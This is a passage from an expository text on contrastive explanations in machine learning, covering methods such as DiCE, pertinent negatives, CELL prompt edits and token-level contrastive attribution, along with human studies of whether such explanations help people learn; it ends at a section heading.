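DiCE's developers tested it with a program standing in for a person. The program was given the original case and DiCE's suggestions, and predicted the classifier's output for a new case from whichever of these the new case most resembled. For cases near the original in the income data, four suggestions gave the program an F1 score of 0.44, against 0.19 for LIME's linear model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the cases with the altered output are found with fewer false alarms. The program did nearly as well with two suggestions as with more, so a few examples can carry a lot of information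 about a classifier, but a person may not extract it as reliably as a program that computes distances. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of explanation methods, still describes DiCE as well suited to finance and healthcare.

### What is present and what is missing

All these methods report a change and leave the reader to infer the reason for the original output. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues wanted to give the reason as well in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). They noted that doctors explain a diagnosis by citing both what they found and what they didn't. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia.

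The Contrastive Explanations Method searches for two kinds of fact. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that would produce the same output by itself. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the output, so it must be absent for the output to stay the same.

The flu classifier from the start of this subject shows how a pertinent positive and a pertinent negative form one explanation. A patient with aches and sneezing but no fever scores 4 for a cold, 3 for flu and 2 for an allergy. Aches alone would tie a cold with flu, and sneezing alone would give an allergy, so the pertinent positive needs both symptoms. Adding a fever would put flu ahead by 6 to 5, so fever is the pertinent negative. The explanation is that the output was a cold because she has aches and sneezing and no fever. LIME only removes parts of the input, so its explanation would not have included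 the absence of fever.

A pertinent negative is also different from a feature that counts against the output. In the original example, sneezing was present and counted against flu, whereas the absence of a fever is a pertinent negative because it helps support a diagnosis of a cold.

To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for the addition δ that makes

*c* × max(*s*₀ − *s*₁, −κ) + βΣ|δₖ| + Σδₖ² + γ‖(*x* + δ) − AE(*x* + δ)‖²

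as small as possible. Here *s*₀ is the original class's score after the addition, and *s*₁ is the highest score of any other class. The first term shrinks as a rival catches up, and stops rewarding further progress once the rival leads by κ. For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input to keep. The penalties then apply to δ alone, and the two scores swap places so that the original class has to win.

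The middle two terms combine an absolute and a squared penalty, a mixture known as an elastic net. Dhurandhar and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the absolute penalty the larger of the two for any change below 0.1. The search therefore tends to remove faint changes to an image but can spread a larger change over several pixels. It would not always give a short answer. In the three-feature example, this setting would still change all three features, and β would have to reach 4 before only *a* changed.

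AE in the last term is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild typical inputs. It rebuilds strange images less accurately than familiar ones, so its error measures how unnatural an altered image is. The term is one way to address the problem of invisible changes to photographs.

The digit experiments used a network that read handwritten numerals with 99.4% accuracy. In two examples, the pertinent negative was a difference that is easy to see. For one 3, it was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5, and for a 4, it was a line that would have closed the top and made it a 9.

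The pertinent positives were less natural. Without the autoencoder, the method highlighted only a small piece of the tail, which was enough for the network to recognize a 2. With the autoencoder, it highlighted a thicker tail and more of the curve, which Dhurandhar and colleagues found easier to interpret, although the network didn't need the extra pixels. A casual reader may prefer the fuller picture, but a developer would want to know that the small piece was enough.

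A second experiment tested the method on a network that sorted a large company's invoices into low, medium and high risk of fraud. Experts reviewed 45 of the network's decisions. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 86.6% of LIME's explanations and 88.2% of those from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a score back through the network to the input. The 2.1-point lead over LRP amounts to about one invoice. The experts also accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, for which the other methods had no equivalent. For one low-risk invoice, the explanation consisted of the supplier's registration with the company, its business identification number, and the fact that it was not in a high-risk country. The experts agreed that a high-risk country would have raised the risk, because the amount was already large. Like the ratings of GLIME, their approval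 doesn't show that the explanations were faithful.

The third experiment used brain scans from 147 people with autism and 146 without. A classifier sorted them by the strength of the connections between 200 brain regions and was right about 61% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues looked at explanations for ten people. In four of the five classified as autistic, the pertinent positives lay mostly in the visual network, and in all five the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, a set of regions that is most active at rest. The pattern was reversed in the other five. These findings agreed with earlier research on autism, but ten explanations of such an inaccurate classifier are weak evidence about autism or about the method.

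In the three experiments, every pertinent positive kept the original output and every pertinent negative changed it. This result is not very informative, because the search accepts only candidates that meet these conditions.

### Choosing the foil

One invoice in the fraud experiment was medium risk, so it had two possible foils, low risk and high risk. The method found that high risk was closer and reported that the supplier was not on a list of forbidden parties. This answers "why not high risk?", but a supplier whose payment was late would more likely ask why the risk wasn't low.

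This happens because the objective accepts a change to any other class. The patient with aches and sneezing has the same problem if she thinks she has an allergy. Her explanation mentions fever, which separates a cold from flu. No added symptom would make the output an allergy, so a method that only adds symptoms can't explain why the output wasn't an allergy. She needs to be told that without the aches, it would have been.

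The obvious fix is to let the person name the foil, or to predict it from the choices people usually make. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) included the foil in the question users ask of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. A user asks why the system ranked one film above another, and the answer is a small set of films from her history whose removal would reverse the order.

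One version of their method gives each film in her history a score between 0 and 1 for how much it supports each recommendation. It then multiplies the score for the higher-ranked recommendation by one minus the score for the lower-ranked one. A film that scores 0.9 for the higher-ranked recommendation and 0.8 for the lower-ranked one gets 0.18, while a film that scores 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.54. The second film is more likely to appear in the explanation because it supports the higher-ranked recommendation much more than the other. An L1 penalty on the combined scores keeps the number of films in the explanation small. Varasteh and colleagues train a network to produce these scores, so the system doesn't need a new search for every question.

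Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, also make the foil part of the question, but use logic to define the shortest answer exactly. Their answers have three parts: what is specific to the fact, what is specific to the foil, and what the two share. The fact's part and the shared part must together guarantee the actual output, and the foil's part and the shared part must together guarantee the alternative. Of the answers that meet these conditions, they choose the one with the fewest terms, and break ties by choosing the one with the most in the shared part. This keeps common features out of the contrast, as Lipton's Difference Condition requires.

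In this framework, the smallest change and the shortest reasons can differ. Suppose a classifier calls any bird with a pouch under its beak a pelican. It calls a bird a seagull if the bird has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The classifier labels a large bird with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing a pelican, and someone asks why it isn't a seagull.

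The smallest change that would make the bird a seagull is to remove the pouch and make the bird small, since it already has a white body and webbed feet. A full explanation of why the altered bird would be a seagull must also mention those two features. The shortest pair of reasons, with four terms instead of five, is that the bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and that it would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing. But this pair changes three things about the bird instead of two. Someone who wants to know what to change needs the first answer, but the second may be better for learning how the classifier tells the birds apart.

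Exact answers take a lot of computation to find. Geibinger and colleagues proved that most versions of the problem are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Roughly, a program has to search through possible explanations and check that no possible input contradicts each one. Their case studies used decision trees only three or four questions deep. In one, a tree classified an iris as the species versicolor rather than virginica because its petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. According to the computed formulas, the tree would have classified it as virginica if its petals had been wider.

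### Rewording a prompt

A language model generates text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, so what counts as a change in its output has to be defined differently. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) lets the user supply a scoring function that compares the original response with a new one. One function estimates how likely the new response is to contradict the original, and another estimates how much less helpful it is. The explanation is the least altered prompt whose response scores above a threshold.

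The CELL method splits the prompt into words or short phrases, blanks some out and has a smaller language model fill the gaps. It sends each new prompt to the model it is explaining, scores the response, and continues from the most promising versions until one scores well enough or it runs out of queries. The change it finds is small but may not be the smallest possible. In one example, Llama 3.1 had answered a question about right-wing conservatism by suggesting that political trends are complex. When CELL removed "right-wing", the model gave the opposite answer.

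Luss and colleagues tried this on 500 prompts about moral questions. With the smaller of two Llama models, CELL found a contradicting response for 58% of the prompts when it replaced single words and 71% when it replaced pairs. The edits made up about 19% and 26% of the prompt's length, respectively. CELL found less helpful responses more often, for 89% and 95% of the prompts.

Another experiment compared CELL with simply asking a language model to edit the prompt so that the response would contradict the original. CELL's edited prompts produced contradictory responses in 75% to 85% of cases, depending on how much randomness the model used, against 12% to 15% for the simple method. But CELL could try many prompts and check each response for contradiction, while the simple method had one attempt. A language model acting as judge also preferred CELL's prompts for staying closer to the original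 meaning, though by a narrower margin.

The scoring function restricts the possible foils but doesn't specify one. A user who asks for a contradiction gets the first one CELL finds, which may not be the answer she expected. For conversations, Luss and colleagues used more specific functions, some based on Grice's maxims. In one example, a model gave clear directions, but when CELL made the assistant's previous message less serious, the model's directions were no longer adequate. This suggests that the tone of the earlier message affected the quality of the later one.

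Altering a prompt can also change the question. In another example, CELL changed a question to Llama about the worst part of its job into one about the most important part, and Llama gave an informative answer. Luss and colleagues took this as a sign of the model's safety training. But the two questions call for different answers anyway, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the difference came from safety training. Luss and colleagues didn't test whether CELL's explanations help people predict a model's responses because, they argued, people can't predict those responses.

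## Why a language model chose this word and not that one

CELL doesn't let a user name the exact alternative she has in mind, but she can do so when the question is about a single word. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The user can then ask why the model wrote this token rather than that one.

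Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary feature attribution tends to give the highest score to "from". That word does affect the prediction, because a verb after "from" has to end in "-ing", which rules out most of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so "from" doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead of either of them.

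Yin and Neubig (2022) argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that ordinary attribution is hard to interpret because it combines the evidence for every feature of the chosen token, including its part of speech, number, tense and meaning, into one score per input word. Asking why the model chose one word rather than a specific alternative, called a foil, separates this evidence. In their example, the input word "dog" explains why the output was "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it was "barking" rather than "walking", since people are less likely to want to stop a dog from walking.

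Naming a foil makes less difference when there are few possible outputs. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and ordinary attributions for several text classifiers. When the only labels were "positive" and "negative", the two kinds of scores correlated above 0.99, perhaps because evidence for one label is evidence against the other. With five medical occupations as labels, the correlation was still around 0.9 for one family of models, but between 0.38 and 0.62 for T5, which generates its label as text.

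### Subtracting one token's score from another's

The idea came to language models from text classifiers. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, studied a classifier that reads a short biography and picks one of 27 professions. Its last layer holds the text as a list of numbers *h* and scores each profession by multiplying *h* by that profession's weights *w*. The gap between two professions is therefore

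*w*(fact) · *h* − *w*(foil) · *h* = [*w*(fact) − *w*(foil)] · *h*.

Only the part of *h* along the direction *w*(fact) − *w*(foil) affects this gap. The rest of *h* adds the same amount to both scores, so Jacovi and colleagues removed it. They then masked some of the words and measured how the fact's probability changed, counting only the fact and the foil. Hitchcock's proposal used the same kind of conditional probability for flu and a cold.

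Masking names and pronouns in biographies labelled "paralegal" reduced that label's share by an average of 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", 1.2 against "accountant" and 0.02 against "composer". About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women, while most of the attorneys were men. The classifier apparently used gender to separate these two similar jobs. An ordinary attribution could have shown that names and pronouns mattered, but not which of the other 26 professions they counted against.

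Yin and Neubig applied the same subtraction to language models. They explain *T* − *F*, where *T* is the logit of the token the model wrote and *F* is the logit of the foil. As with flu and a cold, the other scores don't affect this comparison. A gap of 1 makes the written token about 2.7 times as likely as the foil.

Three existing methods have been adapted to explain why a language model chose one word and not another. Two use the gradient, ∇ᵢ, which measures how quickly a score rises with each number in the embedding *x*ᵢ of input token *i*. The third, erasure, sets that token's embedding to zero and runs the model again.

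| Method | Ordinary score for token *i* | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Sum of the absolute values in ∇ᵢ*T* | Sum of the absolute values in ∇ᵢ(*T* − *F*) |
| Gradient × input | ∇ᵢ*T* · *x*ᵢ | ∇ᵢ(*T* − *F*) · *x*ᵢ |
| Erasure | Fall in *T* when *i* is erased | Fall in *T* − *F* when *i* is erased |

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. The word "from" is (2, 1), and its gradient is (4, 1) for both "barking" and "crying". The word "dog" is (1, 2), and its gradient is (3, 1) for "barking" and (3, −1) for "crying". For "barking", ordinary gradient × input gives "from" a score of 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 and "dog" a score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so "from" looks more important. The contrastive version subtracts the gradient for "crying" from the gradient for "barking". This leaves (0, 0) for "from", which scores 0, and (0, 2) for "dog", which scores 4.

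For gradient × input and erasure, this is the same as subtracting the foil's scores from the fact's, as with the columns in the flu table. The gradient norm is different because it discards signs. The norm for "dog" is 4 for either verb, so subtracting one norm from the other would give 0. Instead, we have to subtract the gradients before taking the norm, which gives 2. Even then, the norm can't show whether a word favoured the fact or the foil.

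Erasure directly measures the effect of removing a word, but it needs a separate run of the model for every input token. The gradient methods score all the tokens in one backward pass, but a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and may not accurately predict the effect of removing the word.

### A test with known grammar

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores pick out the right words by using predictions for which they already knew the evidence. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, with only one sentence in each pair grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the evidence for "themselves" rather than "herself". They report using 12 types of pair, or paradigms, but their tables list 11. These covered pronouns, verbs and their subjects, nouns after "this" or "those", verbs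 that need a living subject, and the words "even" and "ever".

One of their measures ranks the input words by score and takes 1 divided by the rank of the first word that counts as evidence. This gives 1 if the evidence comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. Averaged over the 11 paradigms, their results are:

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
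|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

The contrastive version did better in every case, but often only slightly. Random scores did well because the sentences are so short. The ordinary methods were hardly better than random, and contrastive gradient × input was no better than random on GPT-Neo, a slightly larger model.

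The foil also made things worse in some cases, which the averages don't show. When the evidence was the word just before the prediction, as in "this mouse" rather than "this mice", ordinary gradient × input scored 0.98 on GPT-2 and the contrastive version scored 0.51. But the ordinary method tends to pick the last word whether or not it is the evidence. When an adjective came in between, as in "this upset child", its score fell to 0.35 and the contrastive version scored 0.45. In general, the contrastive versions gained most when the evidence was further from the prediction.

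A high score on this test shows that an explanation agrees with the rules of grammar, which isn't quite the same as being faithful to the model. In "Many people have", either "many" or "people" is enough to show that the verb should be plural, but the test accepts only "people". Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) dropped two of the paradigms for this reason in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. On the rest, they found that the words the test accepts as evidence ranked higher when they divided the logit difference among the input words layer by layer than when they used gradients or erasure.

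In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on about 29,000 examples from real text, where the models had to choose between singular and plural verbs. All the methods explained the difference between the two verbs' logits, but a well-chosen foil didn't make up for a poor way of dividing that difference among the words. With a small Llama 3 model, gradient × input ranked the verb's subject among the top two tokens 37% of the time, compared with 24% for random scores and 88% for AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models. With the smallest GPT-2, gradient × input was no better than chance, and the layer-by-layer method of Ferrando and colleagues did best.

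### Guessing which word came next

Yin and Neubig also ran a simulatability study with ten graduate students in machine learning. They used 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "herself" and "himself" or "son" and "brother". Each student worked on ten pairs, with 40 sentences for each, which made 4,000 judgements in total. The students saw the start of a sentence and usually an explanation of GPT-2's choice, then guessed which of the two words GPT-2 had scored higher. GPT-2 was right in exactly half of the sentences, so a student who always picked the correct word would have scored 50%.

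| Explanation | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Explanation rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Naming the foil improved accuracy by about 1.5 points with either method, a barely statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.050). When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than chance even with a contrastive explanation. The foil had a much larger effect on perceived usefulness with erasure, raising the share of explanations the students rated useful by 18 points. The test was also easier than Hong and Roth's in one respect, because the students saw an explanation of the choice they had to guess, while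 Hong and Roth's judge had to use the explanation of one answer to predict another.

Yin and Neubig also compared explanations across thousands of foils, grouping together those that GPT-2 had rejected on similar evidence for a given fact. When the fact was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female words. When it was "man", a group contained "fruit", "ship" and "glass", which suggests that GPT-2 had used similar evidence to rule out a range of inanimate things. The groups also helped to explain mistakes. When GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name was often among the influential words.

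### From a wrong answer to a wrong token

These experiments used short sentences and foils that the researchers had picked in advance. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind GLIME) asked whether contrastive attribution would help a developer find out why a model had failed at a realistic task. They collected 926 failures on four standard benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH, EvalPlus (writing code) and GAIA2 (acting as an agent, with inputs averaging over 12,000 tokens). The failures came from small open models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with 4 billion parameters for GAIA2 and 0.6 billion for the rest.

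Tan's group took the mistake as the fact and a correct alternative as the foil, as Jacovi and colleagues did when they examined a classifier's errors. In a long answer, somebody first has to find the mistake, which Tan's group defined as the earliest token at which the answer left a correct path. Four large language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models picked exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases and came within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%.

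To find the foil, they looked through the failing model's ten highest-ranked tokens at that point and took the first that would have led to a correct answer. If there was none, they tried the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. Replacing the mistake with the foil had to bring the model back to a correct path. They also required a logit difference of more than 1, since rounding in the computation can shift these differences by about 0.5.

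AttnLRP then divides the logit difference among the input tokens. It works back from the output one layer at a time. Each unit's share of the difference is called its relevance, and the method passes this to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose a unit has the value 6 because one input added 8 and another subtracted 2. If the unit's relevance is 3, the first input receives 3 × 8/6 = 4 and the second receives 3 × −2/6 = −1. Where the model multiplies two quantities, each receives half of the product's relevance. An input token with positive relevance pushed the model towards the mistake, and one with negative relevance pushed it towards the foil.

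### Which failures it explained

In one IFEval task, the user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, without commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the request should have counted against the comma, but it had no negative relevance in this model, though it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues found that this pattern, too little weight on a relevant word, was the most common on all four benchmarks.

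The opposite fault was common in code. One EvalPlus task asked for the even digits between *a* and *b*, and its examples showed that *a* could be the larger number. The small model started its range at *a* instead of at the smaller of the two. The relevance scores pointed to the "(a" in the function's first line, which had far less influence in an 8-billion-parameter model.

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, input scores like these were enough to explain most of the usable failures. For some of the others, the researchers also drew a graph of how relevance moved between token positions from layer to layer. (A later section covers graphs built from sparse learned features.) One prompt asked the model to repeat the request and then suggest two brand names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of opening the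 brackets. The input scores showed strong evidence for both continuations. In the graph, the evidence for the brackets became stronger at layer 16, but the evidence for "First" was stronger in the later layers. The graph shows where in the model the mistake arose, but it doesn't explain why the later layers favoured "First".

MATH was the exception, with many failures unexplained even after the graph analysis. In one, the small model had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1 (the correct value is about 1.415). The error came from how the model calculated the power, not from any word in the prompt. Tan and colleagues think explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons. In another case, the model preferred the wrong token almost entirely because of the marker at the start of the input, and the reasoning written so far had hardly any effect.

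Deciding which cases counted as explained required judgement. Two annotators first sorted the cases independently and agreed on 71% for IFEval, 50% for MATH and 47% for EvalPlus. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. The number of cases is unclear, because the published percentages imply about 145 usable failures outside GAIA2 but an appendix gives the total as 57.

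A more objective test masked the tokens with the highest relevance in 60 failures. The model stopped preferring the mistake after an average of 1.7 tokens were masked, compared with 3.7 when the tokens were chosen using a plain gradient. This is good evidence that the highlighted tokens mattered, though the model may then make a different mistake.

### Larger models and later training

Tan and colleagues then ran larger Qwen3 models on the small model's IFEval failures. Most of them now preferred the foil, and the relevance of the instructions had become clearly negative. The researchers took this as evidence that larger models pay more attention to the user's instructions. But part of the change is arithmetic. Relevance adds up roughly to the logit difference, so the total has to fall when a model comes to prefer the foil. The better evidence is that some of the fall came from the instructions,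 because all of it could have come from elsewhere.

The researchers also followed one model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through its later training, using tasks that an early version had failed. Its preference for the old mistakes weakened steadily, but some improvement was likely whatever the training did, because the tasks were chosen for those failures. The largest change in relevance came early, while the model was learning from example answers, and mostly involved the task description and the answer so far. The relevance of the instructions fell more gradually.

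### When no single token would have helped

Tan and colleagues could use only 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. They excluded the rest mainly because they couldn't find a foil that met the strict rule or couldn't identify the first wrong token.

| Benchmark | Failures | Usable | No suitable foil | No clear wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% | 0% |
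| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% | 5% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% | 6.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% | 43.3% |

The strict rule excluded the most cases on every benchmark except EvalPlus, where finding the mistake was harder. Smaller numbers were excluded because the model never stopped writing or barely preferred the mistake. The published percentages don't add up exactly.

The researchers tested a looser rule on 12 failures, trying three other plausible foils for each. On average, about 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same, and they concluded that a looser rule might be acceptable. But these 12 failures already had a foil that met the strict rule, so the test doesn't show what would happen in the excluded cases, where no suitable token could be found. If a small model can't do a task at all, correcting one token won't fix its answer, and a contrast with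 that token explains at most one step of the failure.

The strict rule also isn't why the method left some failures unexplained, since MATH had the highest share of usable pairs but the lowest share of explained failures. The rule limited how many failures the researchers could examine, but whether input words could explain a failure depended on the kind of error.

For mistakes that build up over many steps, Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps. *DeltaTrace* (2026) already covers longer stretches of text. It masks parts of the prompt, measures how much the score of the complete response, including its reasoning, drops, and divides that drop among the masked tokens, so a developer doesn't have to find the first wrong token. But it compares two prompts for the same response, so a developer who wants to know why the model gave this answer rather than the correct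 one would still have to supply the correct answer and compare the two sets of scores.

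## Do people learn from contrastive explanations, and do they prefer them?

A developer who compares a wrong token with the right one wants to understand the model. People who take advice from an AI system usually care more about the decision itself, and some want to get better at making it. Giving them recommendations with explanations may not help them improve. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina found that doing so didn't improve people's own decisions, even when the explanations contained facts worth learning.

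Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people can fail to learn from AI explanations partly because of what the explanations contain. Most systems justify only their own recommendation, so a user who was leaning towards another choice doesn't find out what was wrong with it. The researchers built a system that predicts the user's likely choice and explains why its own recommendation is better, and tested it in an experiment with 628 people in the final analysis.

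### Predicting what the user would choose

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys exercising indoors in a group. The system has four modules:

1. A task model scores each exercise for Natalie and recommends the best one, pilates. This is the fact.
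2. A model of human choices predicts which other exercise people would be most likely to pick, resistance training. This is the foil.
3. A contrast module finds the criteria on which the two exercises differ.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns these differences into a short text and adds any everyday knowledge the reader needs, such as the fact that pilates stretches the muscles.

The first two modules use the same scoring formula, which covers how strenuous an exercise is, which goals it serves, and where and with whom people usually do it. They weight these criteria differently. The task model learned its weights from 322 comparisons between exercises by an expert in kinesiology (the study of human movement). The human model learned its weights from 100 choices by 20 people recruited online.

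The contrast module subtracts one exercise's weighted scores from the other's, as in the flu table's comparison of flu and a cold. Suppose pilates scores 3 for flexibility and 1 for muscle building, resistance training scores 0 and 2, and they tie on everything else. The differences are +3 for flexibility and −1 for muscle building. The explanation says that resistance training may build more muscle, recommends pilates for flexibility, and leaves out intensity and setting. The one-sided explanation covered all of Natalie's needs, including indoor group classes, but never mentioned resistance training.

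The human model describes an average person, so it was only fairly good at predicting individuals. Given two exercises, it correctly predicted which one a person would prefer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's first choice was also often the right answer, because averaging over many people cancels out some of their mistakes. In those cases, the system used the model's second choice as the foil. Many earlier systems use the AI's own second choice as the foil, which would have produced the same exercise about 63% of the time.

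### Five questions without the AI

Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then another five alone. One group saw contrastive explanations that used the predicted foil, described on screen as many people's choice. Another saw the same kind of explanation with a random exercise as the foil. A third group chose an exercise first, and the system then explained why its recommendation was better than their choice. Of the other two groups, one saw one-sided explanations and one had no AI.

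The table shows average scores on the last five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Condition | Later score without AI | Compared with no AI | Compared with one-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 0.47 | Higher (*p* < 0.001) | Higher (*p* = 0.02) |
| Person's own choice as foil | 0.43 | Higher (*p* = 0.006) | No significant difference |
| Random foil | 0.41 | Higher (*p* = 0.02) | Not reported |
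| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | No significant difference | – |
| No AI | 0.32 | – | – |

People who saw explanations with the predicted foil scored 8 percentage points higher than those who saw one-sided explanations, or about 0.4 of a question out of five. The gain was modest, but it took only 14 practice questions. One-sided explanations may also have taught people something, since those who saw them scored 7 points higher than people who had no AI. That difference was significant until the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

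The comparisons with people who had no AI help may also be a little too favorable to the AI, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had AI help. This shouldn't affect the comparisons between different explanations.

It is less clear that the foil has to be a good prediction of the person's choice. Predicted foils led random ones by 6 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that random foils were often reasonable here because most exercises suit a person in some way, whereas a random medical treatment would usually be absurd. But people whose own choice was the foil scored 0.43, although they should have learned the most if learning depended mainly on the foil's accuracy. This may be because the system had nothing to contrast when their choice matched its recommendation,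 so it gave them a one-sided explanation.

The benefit also depended on people's willingness to consider other views, as measured by a questionnaire. With a predicted foil, people who scored high on the questionnaire averaged 0.52 on the later questions, while those who scored low averaged 0.42. With one-sided explanations, the two groups did about equally well.

### Two wrong answers to compare

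The AI groups for which the researchers report a figure answered 56% to 58% of the 14 practice questions correctly, compared with 31% for people without AI. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 questions (71%), so the average participant would have done better by always following it.

Contrastive explanations didn't help people reject bad advice either. On the four questions where the system was wrong, people who saw a one-sided explanation followed the system's recommendation 58% of the time. The rate was also 58% when the explanation compared the recommendation with the answer people were predicted to choose, 59% when it used their actual choice, and 54% when it used a random alternative. Across the AI groups, people answered only 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 29% for people without AI.

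The foil may have made the bad advice look better. On those four questions, the system recommended the wrong exercise that the human model ranked highest, and the predicted foil was another wrong exercise that the human model ranked lower. The explanation could be entirely correct about why the recommended exercise was better than the foil without showing that it was the best of the seven, and neither of the two was the best.

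Naming a foil also drew attention to it. People who rejected the recommendation chose the foil more often if the explanation had named it than if they had seen only a one-sided explanation. They chose a random foil about as often as a predicted one.

### Guessing what a questioner meant

This system needs data on what people choose. A chatbot answering an unexpected question doesn't have that data, so it has to infer the foil from the question and the situation, as people do in conversation.

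Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people work out what a "why" question is asking, using five short scenarios in three versions each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The questioner might want to know why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. About 50 people chose the meaning they thought the questioner had in mind.

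Three other groups of about 50 chose among the same alternatives but answered different questions. One group said what could happen next, without knowing what Sally had done. Of the two groups that knew, one said which alternative was closest to what happened, and the other said what could have happened instead.

The last group's answers best predicted the foil, the alternative people thought the questioner had in mind. How often that group chose an alternative correlated at 0.82 with how often people picked it as the foil, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

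Learning the outcome can change which alternative seems relevant. In one version of the scenario, only Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the reader may assume that she is hot too or is doing Frank a favor, and wonder instead why she didn't use the air conditioning.

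The wording probably explains part of the 0.82, since "what could have happened instead" is close to a definition of a foil. Still, the result is a reason for caution about two common ways of choosing a foil. Many algorithms use the alternative closest to the actual output. A model of what people usually choose, like the one in the exercise system, relies on what they would expect beforehand. The expected alternative may still be the better foil for teaching, where the aim is to correct a likely mistake and nobody has asked a question.

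Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the 15 questions to four language models, sampling 50 answers to each question. The table shows how often each model's most common answer matched the most common human answer.

| Model | Matches out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 5 |

With three options per question, random guessing would match about five times. The two better models matched far more often, but they didn't seem to choose the foil the way people do. Their judgments about what else could have happened accounted for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choice of foil and 31% in Llama's, compared with 67% in people's. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the test doesn't show how well they would do if they could reason first. Newer models have since replaced all four.

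Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why. Winikoff also recommends letting users name it. If they don't, Winikoff's method works out the answer for every possible foil and includes every reason that appears in at least one answer. This avoids guessing the wrong foil but can make the explanation longer.

Naming a foil can make an explanation much shorter. In one of Winikoff's examples, a software agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of this action has six reasons, including that Ann, who keeps a coffee machine in her office, is out. If someone asks why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two reasons remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same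 length while full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

### What people say they want

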